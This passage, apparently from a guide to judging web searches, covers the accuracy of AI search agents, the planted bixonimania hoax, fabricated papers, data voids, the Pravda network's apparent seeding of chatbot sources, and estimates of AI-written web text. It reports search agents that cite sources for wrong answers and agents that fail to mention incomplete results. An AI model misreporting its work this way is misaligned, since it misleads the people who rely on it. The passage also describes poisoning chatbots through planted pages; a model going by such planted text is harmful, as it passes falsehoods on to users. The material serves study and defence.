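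*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a BrowseComp-style question. It asks when a film came out, and identifies three of its actors only by roles they played in other films. Any two of the actors have several films in common, but all three appear together only in *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012). Anyone can confirm the answer from a cast list, but finding it takes several searches. Real BrowseComp questions have more obscure clues.

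*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave some of these questions to trained annotators, who used only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved only 30%, although every answer was on the web.

AI agents do much better. The 11 models that *LiveBrowseComp* evaluated scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp. By November 2026, Chen and colleagues had reached 80% with a fairly small open model that checked its own answers and sometimes retried. They list DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 83%, while *LiveBrowseComp* had measured the same model at 61% with a simpler set-up. *Jais 3* (2026) cautions that BrowseComp scores from different set-ups are not strictly comparable, so anyone reporting a search by an agent should name the tools as well as the model.

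These scores exaggerate how well the agents search, because some of the answers come from memory. One model got 44.5% of the questions right within four attempts without any search tools. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data, where models can learn them during training.

To get around this, *LiveBrowseComp* used new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. The same models scored only 28% to 43%, while people solved 31%, about the same share as before. *EvoBrowseComp* also used recent facts, and people gave up on 78% of its questions after two hours. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46% with search tools and 9% without. The agents therefore matched or beat patient humans on facts the models could not have memorised, and most people checking a claim don't search for two hours. Both tests date from mid-2026,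 and newer models probably do better.

So better agents raise s for obscure truths that are on the web. The tests can't show more than that, because every question in them has an answer that somebody found online. Of the woman's four conditions, they measure only whether a search would pick a record out of the index. With her figures, a perfect search would raise s only from 0.29 to 0.34, because the index has a 40% chance of holding the record. If the index had a 90% chance of holding it but her search had only a 30% chance of finding it there, s would be 0.23, and an agent with an 80% chance of finding it would raise s to 0.62.

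An agent also has to report accurately when it fails to find an answer, and many don't. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 63 failures of a search agent on BrowseComp questions. The agent declined to answer in 33 of them. In the other 30, it named the wrong person, place or work and cited a source for it, so someone relying on the agent would have thought it had found the answer.

Agents can also give too much weight to a search that finds nothing. *LiveBrowseComp* used a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents and removed every document that supported a right answer. On average, six models answered 26% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 6% after searching the remaining documents. A sensible searcher would have kept a plausible answer when the collection could not have confirmed it. However, the collection still contained documents that resembled the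 removed ones, which may have misled the models as much as the lack of support did.

An agent sometimes overlooks a useful page in its search results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) put a page with the answer at the top of the results, and two models often didn't open it. One of them, Nemotron, used up its search budget and gave no answer in 19 of 51 trials even when it already had the decisive passage.

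Claims that something is the only one of its kind need particular care. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant item in a large collection. The best, Opus 5.5, scored 64% on a measure that penalises both missed items and wrong ones. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex software rarely said their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half the collection. If an agent reports that no other lighthouse in the county ever moved, the woman should ask which sources it searched and how much of them it read.

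### When the search itself has failed

İlter's audit of reference lists shows how badly a search that finds nothing can mislead when the search itself did not work. For the first version, published in January 2026, a program extracted citations from the 50 surveys and tried to look them up. İlter reported that 17% were phantom references. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the result in a corrected version in November 2026.

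The program had flagged 939 of 5,514 citations. İlter matched 731 of them to entries in the surveys' bibliographies, and none of these was a fabrication. New automatic lookups confirmed 652 of the 731 straight away. The other 208 flagged items matched no entry and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines that the program had treated as citations.

Most of the errors came from extracting the citations from PDF files, which often loses the spaces between words. Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. When the space after a DOI was lost, the program treated the next words as part of it, found no result for the whole string, and recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 citations that it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had incomplete identifiers. Missing spaces also stopped real titles from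 matching their records.

The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys. Those surveys contained a third of the references, including nine of the 13 fabricated ones that İlter eventually found. The first version had flagged hundreds of real works and caught no fabrications. İlter also withdrew a claim that the rate had stayed stable over 16 months, because the surveys spanned only four and a half months.

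For the new audit, İlter read the references from the surveys' source files, which avoids most of these errors. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of these were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications.

The new audit also keeps "not found" separate from "not checked". İlter classed a reference as not found only if every lookup had run to completion and no record had a title at least 50% similar to the cited one. A reference counted as not checked if any lookup failed and no other lookup confirmed the work, or if the entry had too little text to search for. A lookup that fails for technical reasons would have failed whether or not the work existed, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's belief. The same is true when a person's library database times out.

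Even a completed search that finds nothing can be weak grounds for an accusation. After a second round of searching, 138 references still had no match, and İlter judged only seven of them, about 5%, to be fabricated. Most of the others were real works, or things like blog posts and model documentation that scholarly indexes don't cover. Failing to find a match multiplied the odds of fabrication by nearly 40, but those odds had started at about one in 700, so fabrication was still unlikely.

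The corrected figures have limits. İlter prepared the verdicts with the help of an AI assistant, no second person checked them independently, and most rest on records the program had already found rather than on a new search. The rate also comes from surveys in one field over a few months. But these weaknesses are small compared with the error İlter corrected, and checking a few dozen flagged citations by hand would probably have exposed it at the start. İlter now recommends such a check before publishing a rate based on citations extracted from PDFs.

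### A procedure for judging a miss

Someone checking a single claim can take similar precautions:

1. Name the index that should hold the item. For the lighthouse, a newspaper archive that includes the county's papers for 1911 is a much better choice than the open web. If no such index comes to mind, a miss will say very little.
2. Run a control search, which means searching the same index for a comparable item that is known to exist. If the control doesn't turn up, a miss for the real item is close to worthless.
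3. Search for variants of the item, such as older place names, other spellings, neighbouring years, other languages, and the author instead of the title. The woman might try "light tower removed inland" for any year from 1910 to 1913.
4. Decide between "found", "not found" and "not checked", and note the index, the queries and the date.

A control should resemble the real item in date, place and prominence, because nearly any newspaper archive will turn up the sinking of the *Titanic*. It should also come from outside the index. If the woman chose controls she had already found online, they would all turn up and she would learn nothing. A plaque on the harbour wall or a printed town history would give her better ones.

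A handful of controls gives only a rough idea of s, since an index that finds comparable events only 55% of the time would still find five out of five about one time in 20. She also can't use the controls to judge whether a newspaper would have reported the lighthouse's move, because she chose events she knew somebody had recorded, so she has to judge that separately.

Suppose she estimates a 95% chance that a newspaper would have covered the move and a 90% chance that the archive would turn up such a report. Her s is about 0.85. With f at 0.05, finding nothing would lower her probability from 50% to about 14%, compared with 43% after her first search. If the archive turns out to have no issues from 1911, she should write down "not checked" and stay at 50%.

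## Recognising how a false claim came to be findable

If the woman finds a report of the lighthouse's move in the archive, she needs to know how likely she was to find one even if the story is false. That depends on how a false story could have reached the index. Someone may have planted it deliberately or put it in a fake paper. Software may have garbled an old page. So little may have been written about the subject that all the results come from one publisher with a stake in it, or the results may come from people explaining that the story is untrue. Most of these routes leave traces that she can look for in a few minutes.

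### A planted disease

Bixonimania is a fake eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with her team in early 2024. It supposedly comes from the blue light of screens and turns the eyelids pink or dark. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students a clear example of how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers.

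The team put only a few pages online. They published two posts on the blogging site Medium, including one on 16 March 2024 that asked how many people suffered from bixonimania. They also put two reports on Preprints.org, a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed. On 26 April, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) claimed to have detected the condition in photographs and put its frequency at roughly 1 in 90,000 people. On 6 May, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) claimed that a trial had brought it on by exposing people to blue light. The team made up the authors too. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

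Anyone who reads the May preprint can see that it is a joke. The trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. The "blue" light had a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which covers green, yellow and red. The listed funders were the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the University of Fellowship of the Ring.

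Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine, citing a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others only described discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis, allergies and other kinds of pigmentation, then suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

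She attributes this mainly to training data, since developers train models on huge public collections of web pages. The dates suggest that live web search also played a large part. The April answers came before the May preprint existed and within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need longer than six weeks to collect text, train a model and release it. If the chatbots did find the pages by searching, users who checked their answers with a web search would have found the same pages and learned almost nothing.

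The claim then got into a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes and published the results in *Cureus* that November as *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. One sentence of their discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the May preprint. They also make the claim a little firmer by writing that research on the mechanism is underway, whereas the preprint had said only that it was warranted. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real. That is plausible, but she gives no measurements from before and after.

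*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, after 16 months. *Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April, and several chatbots then began to describe the disease correctly. On 10 April Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

The dates are a better guide to other cases than the jokes, because a serious forger would leave the jokes out. If 1 in 90,000 people had bixonimania, there would be about 90,000 cases in the world. Doctors would have seen some of them before 2024, perhaps under another name, and a real paper would cite their descriptions. *Bixonimania* instead cites two articles from 2023 with "bixonimania" in their titles, a year before the team invented the word. Looking up either of these phantom references, or the authors' employer, Austeria Horizon University, would have exposed the preprint.

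A reader can trace a claim that engineers moved a lighthouse in 1911 by finding the earliest page that makes it. If that page is a blog post from 2024, the claim may still be true, since the blogger could have read the harbour board's minutes. But then the blogger should be able to say where the minutes are.

### Fabricated papers in scholarly search

Fabricated papers reach scholarly search engines by ordinary routes. Someone uploads a paper to a repository or publishes it in a journal with low standards, and Google Scholar's crawler collects it. Google Scholar lists papers on mostly technical criteria, and users cannot restrict a search to peer-reviewed work, so the paper appears in the same format as every other result.

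Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, looked for papers whose authors had pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it properly. They searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data", and found 227 papers. They read these together and set aside 88 that used the phrases legitimately or acknowledged the AI tool. In the other 139 (61%), the authors had apparently used a chatbot without saying so.

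Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals that the main citation databases don't cover, 19 were in journals they do cover, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. Thirty-two were about computing, 27 about the environment, 20 about health and 60 about other subjects. Haider and colleagues stress the first three subjects, which make up 57% of the total, because they bear on policy and attract people who want to influence it.

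A web search for the titles of the health and environment papers found the 20 health papers at 46 addresses and the 27 environment papers at 56, most often on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers can upload papers without review. Retracting such a paper from a journal therefore doesn't remove it from search results, and a reader who finds a copy elsewhere may see no sign of the retraction.

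The sample shows that such papers are findable, but it can't show how common they are. It includes only papers whose authors carelessly left the phrases in, and Haider and colleagues describe their cases as easily recognisable. Undisclosed use of a chatbot also doesn't prove that a paper's results are false, since someone may have done a real experiment and had ChatGPT write the introduction. A leftover phrase is a good reason to distrust a paper, but its absence means very little, because an author can delete it in seconds and newer models use different phrases.

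Later investigations have started from people instead of phrases, and they suggest a motive for fabricating papers. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) began when a member of the team found a paper on Google Scholar under their own name that they had not written. The subject matched their field, but the co-authors did not exist at the institutions given and the text made no sense. A web search led to a ResearchGate account with hundreds of papers in several fields, and then to four similar accounts.

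The five accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers. About a thousand seemed to exist to cite particular people. Many of the rest were apparently real older papers that the account holders had uploaded again, adding themselves as co-authors. The clearest evidence is that the team found 240 groups of papers in which every paper cited exactly the same works. Independent authors almost never do this, even when writing on closely related topics. These groups supplied 22 of one researcher's 27 citations on ResearchGate and 224 of another's 436.

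For comparison, the team ran the same test on almost 35,000 physics papers. It found 309 groups, but nearly all were tiny, and the physics data leave out citations to papers outside the collection, which makes reference lists look more alike than they are. The ResearchGate data have a similar weakness, because the team could collect only about a quarter of the references, and two lists that match in part may differ in full. The team also judged the papers to be AI-generated from their appearance, without a systematic test. Being cited by one of the groups doesn't prove that a researcher paid for it, since the account holders may have added other names to make the pattern look natural.

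However, people sell citations. *Discovering another citations-for-sale scheme* (Richardson, 2025) describes a WhatsApp advertisement offering 100 Google Scholar citations for $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent customer whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. The sellers only need an index to count the papers, even if nobody reads or believes them, so a dull subject no longer offers much protection against fabrication in scholarly search.

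Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake articles on several preprint servers, plagiarised from real ones and credited to people who don't exist. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found the first when she checked Google Scholar to see who had cited her. According to Retraction Watch, it seemed to be a rewrite of a preprint by her and two colleagues. The researchers who gain most from the citations deny any involvement, and nobody has established who uploaded the articles.

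A rewritten paper is awkward to check because its claims may be true even though no second team found the same thing. A searcher who treated O'Brien's preprint and the rewritten version as two studies would count the same study twice.

The ResearchGate papers suggest several things to look for:

- The authors have no trace outside the site, such as a staff page or earlier work.
- The reference list is very short, or a few names dominate it.
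- The text consists of loosely connected bullet points or very short paragraphs, even if the figures and tables look professional.
- The account has posted several papers a month on unrelated subjects, with file names that differ only by a number.

No single sign is decisive. A retired engineer who writes about lighthouses may have no staff page, and beginners often write short reference lists. Looking at several papers by the same author helps more than studying one, because the odd patterns are mostly things that repeat from paper to paper.

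### Errors that machines copy

A false term can also spread without anyone meaning to deceive. Electron microscopy is a real technique, and biologists call some growing cells vegetative, but "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced the phrase to two-column articles printed in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* in the 1950s. When someone digitised the pages, the software read across the gap between the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other.

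The phrase appeared again in 2017 and 2019 in papers by Iranian researchers, probably through a separate mistake. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

Language models learned the phrase too. Snoswell and colleagues asked several models to continue passages from the original articles. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, still produced it. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. By 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Some of their authors may have got it from a chatbot and others from a bad translation, but the count doesn't show how many did each. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one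 of its journals and later issued a correction.

A search for the phrase would have found an old journal, several recent papers and a fluent explanation from a chatbot, all of which seem to support it. A genuine technique also has a definition, a textbook chapter, a manufacturer that sells the equipment and laboratories that offer courses. If every search result uses a term and none explains it, the term may well be an accident. It also helps to search for the nearest familiar term, in this case "scanning electron microscopy", and check whether the sentence would make more sense with it.

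Old newspapers have narrow columns, so text extraction in the woman's archive can join lines from separate articles. A search might show a line from 1911 that reads "the lighthouse was moved forty metres inland", when the page has a council report with a line ending in "the lighthouse" beside an item about a chapel that "was moved forty metres inland". İlter's citation-checking program missed real works because it misread PDF files, and here the same kind of fault would create a false hit. Archives usually show the scanned page next to the extracted text, so she can rule this out by checking the scan.

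### Data voids and coordinated sites

Some queries have almost no good results for a false page to compete with. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft called such a query a data void, and he and the researcher danah boyd developed the idea in *Data Voids* (2019). One of the several kinds they describe opens when news breaks in a place that few people had searched for. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people searched for the town's name, which until then had mostly returned things like maps and weather forecasts. Anyone who published quickly could fill the results, and some people did so with false stories about the gunman's politics.

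Another kind of data void opens when somebody coins a term, publishes material that uses it, and then gets other people to search for it. Bixonimania fits this description, although its inventors had better motives than most. No doctor had written a page on bixonimania, so nothing reliable could outrank the blog posts. Old terms that reputable writers have abandoned can cause the same problem, since the people who still use them may have something to sell.

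A data void can still return many search results. Banchhor and colleagues compare about 150 million search results on treatments for dark circles with only around 100 indexed articles on the condition. A searcher could easily miss the research among so many pages.

The argument over the Pravda network is largely about how much such gaps explain. The network consists of about 150 websites, unconnected to the Russian newspaper Pravda, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but attracts few human readers, so some researchers suspect that it exists mainly to get its claims into the training data and search results of AI systems, a practice they call LLM grooming.

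In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested this by putting 15 false claims that the network had spread to ten chatbots. Each claim came in three versions: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, and some answers linked to Pravda sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), got very different results. They asked four chatbots about claims linked to Kremlin disinformation and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 8% of answers, and in most of those they warned that the source was disputed or unverified. The references came mainly in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude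 that the chatbots lacked better material and that the evidence does not show successful manipulation.

The two rates come from different tests, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had pushed, and two of its three kinds of question were worded to favour the false answer. Its 33% is a reasonable estimate of how often someone would get a false answer if they had already met one of these claims and asked about it in the same terms. The 5% comes from other questions and fewer chatbots. Neither rate applies to chatbot answers in general, and both tests are old enough that current systems may do better or worse.

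The explanations are also compatible. A gap in coverage explains why a chatbot would use a Pravda page, but not why anyone publishes millions of pages that few people read. Even if the network intended to groom chatbots, that doesn't prove it succeeded, and on well-covered subjects it seems mostly to have failed. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare similar claims with similarly thin coverage, some that the network had pushed and some that it hadn't. If chatbots repeated the pushed claims much more often, the seeding itself would be having an effect.

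For someone checking a single claim, it hardly matters whether the network was aiming at chatbots, at readers or at nobody in particular. If the network has published a false claim that nobody else has written about, a search in the claim's own words will probably find it, so f is high in all three cases.

She can test for a void by changing the query. Suppose she reads that a named official in a small country has bought a villa with aid money. Searching for the official's name and "villa" may return only pages that repeat the claim. Searching for the official's name alone, or for aid spending in that country, shows whether news organisations with reporters there cover the subject. If they barely cover it, she would do better to look for a property register.

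Coordinated sites also tend to resemble one another. They may share a page layout, post the same text in several languages within minutes of each other, or cite the same anonymous channel. News agencies distribute identical text too, but they put their name on it, and a reader can ask them for a correction.

### Hits that come from exposing a hoax

A false claim often becomes much easier to find once people expose it. The table shows roughly what a search for "bixonimania" could have turned up at different times.

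| Time of search | Pages about the disease | How they treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2024 | None | No information |
| June 2024 | Two blog posts and two preprints | As real |
| December 2024 | The same, and a peer-reviewed paper | As real |
| Late 2026 | Retraction and withdrawal notices, and many articles about the hoax | Almost all as invented |

Someone who only counted results would have become more confident with each new one, and most confident after the hoax became public. News outlets were still adding results in the second half of 2026. On 20 September, the Slovak television channel ta3 retold the story in *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026) ("AI fell for an invented disease and gave out health advice"). Searching in other languages is good practice when a first search finds nothing, but a searcher who can't read Slovak might take this page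 as a sign that doctors in Slovakia also know the condition.

The number of search results does little to distinguish a real but rare disease from a famous hoax. A real one might produce at least ten results 90% of the time, while a famous hoax would almost always produce that many. Finding at least ten results would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which is very slight evidence against the disease being real. Opening one of the results could settle the question.

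Reading the search snippet is often not enough. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, an essay on the website of the vaccine organisation Gavi, captions its opening picture "It looks like I've got bixonimania!" The caption is a joke, but on its own it reads like a patient's remark. The summary of the ta3 article first says that the illness had symptoms, scientific texts and a history of its own, and only in the next sentence says that it never existed. A search engine could show the caption without the rest of the essay, or the summary's first sentence without the second.

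Reports exposing a false claim also need to be read carefully, because most writers retell other people's accounts. Smithsonian magazine, citing *Nature*, reports that at least one of the preprints contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The May preprint does not contain that sentence. A reader who checked only that preprint might briefly wonder whether the reports were exaggerated, until she saw that it mentions the Sideshow Bob Foundation, a clear sign of a hoax.

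It helps to sort the hits by whether each page asserts the claim, denies it, or only mentions it, as the forum thread about the lighthouse did. If the pages that assert a claim all come before a certain month and the pages after it nearly all deny it, something probably happened in that month, and she can look for the report that prompted the change. For bixonimania, that leads to April 2026 and the article in *Nature*.

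Adding "hoax" or "fake" to the query can find such a report quickly, but it also returns pages that use the word for other reasons, and the searcher has to read those too. A search for "lighthouse moved hoax" might return a local historian's complaint that people wrongly call the move a hoax.

Pages presenting bixonimania as real stood almost unchallenged for two years, even though its inventor wanted people to know the truth and a leading journal reported the story. Most false claims never get that much attention, so failing to find a debunking is very weak evidence that a claim is true.

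## Estimating how much AI-written text a search returns

Published estimates of the share of the web written by AI run from about 7% to 74%. They measure different things, and none of them measures the chance that a search turns up a false claim, so the woman doesn't have a good reason to discount everything she finds online by one of these percentages.

### Four shares that headlines confuse

An estimate can refer to the AI-written share of all pages, of new pages, of sites, or of search results. Suppose the web consisted of nine old sites with 100 human-written pages each and one new site with 300 AI-written pages. AI systems would have written 25% of all pages, 100% of the new pages and 10% of the sites. A search could return anything from 0% to 100% AI-written text, depending on which sites cover the subject.

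In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of all web pages whose text an AI system had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages across all languages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, the public web archive. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but took only English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots. They calculated a second share for pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that this second share describes only dated pages, not the web as a whole, because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code.

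Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took at most one page per site and call their result a share of new websites, but only the page had to be new to the archive, so a new article on an old site could also count.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, counting a site only if AI systems had written most or all of its informational prose. This excludes a blog whose author has a chatbot polish her drafts. The study covered 117,069 sites from Common Crawl and 18,169 sites from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to queries.

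| What the share covers | Period | AI-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Newly archived English pages, at most one per site | First half of 2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
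| All sites in the Common Crawl sample | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% | He and Govindan |
| Sites first archived in early 2026 | January to July 2026 | 20.9% | He and Govindan |
| Sites in Bing's how-to results | February to August 2025 | 13.6% | He and Govindan |

The same sample of sites gives both 7.3% and 20.9%, and a news report could cite either. The two figures of 35% also agree less closely than they seem to, because one covers pages that were new in the first half of 2025, while the other covers pages published since late 2022, including many from 2023, when AI-written pages were still rare.

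Marketing firms have published higher figures. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite estimates that nearly half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated. Ahrefs reported in 2025 that 74% of new pages include some AI content, a much looser test. He and Govindan object that earlier studies, including Ahrefs's, used either detectors of unknown accuracy or samples that don't represent the web.

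### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

All these studies infer authorship from a detector, a program that looks for statistical patterns more common in AI-generated text than in human writing. A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. The pages it flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

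flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 12% of pages. The true share of AI-written pages is then 0.10 / 0.78, or 12.8%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 128 would be AI-written, and the detector would flag 103 of them and miss 25. It would also flag 17 of the 872 human-written pages, for a total of 120 flagged pages.

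The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in this example, but small changes in specificity can change the estimate a lot. With a specificity of 0.95, the true share would be 9.3%, and with 0.90 it would be 2.9%. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it, and these vary between kinds of page.

To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on web snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI-generated text, and counted every flag as a mistake. They had set their main detector, an open model from Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written text in standard tests. On the old web pages, it flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They measured sensitivity on collections of text known to be AI-generated, and found that it was 0.72 on one large English collection and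 only 0.36 for other languages. They then estimated the error rates and the AI-written share together with a statistical model.

The estimated share is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. This interval understates the real uncertainty because it assumes the model is correct. Nobody can repeat the pre-2022 test on pages from 2026, so a rise in flagged pages could come from more AI-written pages or more false alarms. The main model lets the detector's error rates change once, after 2021. Holding them constant raises the estimate to 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small trial that let specificity drift gradually, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%, and there was no way to tell from the data which treatment was right.

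Pew's 10% covers only English pages, for which Visokay and colleagues estimate 33%, so the two estimates differ by more than the table suggests. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues calculate that if they had kept short pages and menu text, their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages. That range is still above Pew's 10%, although they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure. The teams also used different settings for the same detector. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5%, so Pew's probably also flags fewer recent pages.

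Both teams find that AI-written text is much more common on .com addresses (9% in Pew's figures for early 2026, and 29.5% in the corrected ones) than on .edu and .gov addresses (about 1% and 6%).

Detectors also go out of date. He and Govindan used one called Binoculars and combined its scores for 15 pages from each site. On their test sites, this method mislabelled 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed about 2% of the AI-written ones. But in September 2026 they made 67 new sites with Wix's updated AI website builder, and the method detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector detected all the Wix sites, but He and Govindan calculate that checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

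They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The AI-written share of new sites peaked at 25.0% in the first half of 2025 and then dipped, and they suspect this is because newer models are harder to detect, rather than because people are writing more of the sites again. Results from Visokay and colleagues also suggest that detectors can miss AI-written text, since Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram's open model flagged.

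A detector that gives a fair estimate for millions of pages can still be unreliable for a single page. Pew compared Pangram's open and commercial detectors on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96%. Two detectors would agree on most pages anyway, because most are plainly human-written. If both flagged about the same number of pages, Pew's figures imply that each labeled as human-written roughly a third of the pages the other flagged. According to He and Govindan, if 5% of sites were AI-written, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would be wrong about one flagged site in six, even if it missed none.

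### What reaches the search results

The Bing figures come closest to what a searcher sees. For 44% of the how-to queries, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI-written site, and for 64% at least one of the top twenty did. Individual AI-written sites appeared about as often as other sites, so they also supplied about 14% of the links to sites that He and Govindan could classify. However, the two researchers could classify fewer than a third of the 59,046 sites in the results, because they needed 15 pages of substantial English prose from each, which excluded smaller sites.

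An old site can still host AI-written text, so the date of a page is more useful than the age of its domain for judging whether AI wrote it. Two thirds of the AI-written sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some had changed hands. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites stayed in operation and started using AI to write their pages. Among 883 AI-written sites with enough pages from both periods, Binoculars flagged 5% of the pages from before ChatGPT and 65% of the later ones.

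AI-written text could make up a larger share of search results than of the index if the ranking favoured it. Researchers raised this possibility early on and called it source bias. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, by Dai and colleagues (2024), is one of the early papers. Neural retrievers match a query to pages by comparing learned representations of their meaning, while older systems mainly match words. According to He and Govindan's summary, the early studies found that neural retrievers favoured AI-generated text but word-matching systems did not.

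In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 queries from a standard collection and fetched ten web pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small language model, write 20 articles per query, each based on a random selection of the ten pages. They instructed the model to act as a search-marketing specialist and include distinctive keywords from the selected pages. They added the articles to each query's web pages one at a time, raising the AI-written share from zero to two thirds, and recorded what two ranking systems put in the top ten.

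| AI-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, word-matching system | Share of top ten, language model as ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

AI-written articles made up a much larger share of both systems' top results than of the pool. The experiment doesn't show that AI authorship itself caused this, because the articles combined material from pages that Google already ranked highly, and the model wrote them to rank well. A human marketer with the same pages and keywords might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test this. The word-matching system favoured the articles about as much as the language model did, which early work on source bias would not predict, so the keywords probably explain a good part of the result.

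Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with misleading articles. This time the model wrote each article without the web pages, and a second step replaced correct details with plausible wrong ones. With the pool again two thirds AI-written, these articles made up 19% of the top ten results in the word-matching system and almost none when a language model did the ranking. So the ranking system can greatly affect whether false pages surface, at least when there are ten decent pages to rank above them, which may not be the case for an obscure query.

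Evidence from a real search engine, Bing, shows no clear preference for or against AI-written sites. They ranked very slightly lower than other sites in its top twenty, with a median rank of 12 against 11. But this comparison leaves out sites that didn't reach the top twenty, and the ranks would look much the same if Bing were excluding many AI-written sites or letting them in too easily. AI-written sites were more common in the Bing results than in the Common Crawl sample (13.6% against 7.3%), but He and Govindan attribute this mainly to timing, since all the Bing searches date from 2025 and the sample goes back to 2020.

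### Whether AI-written pages are less accurate

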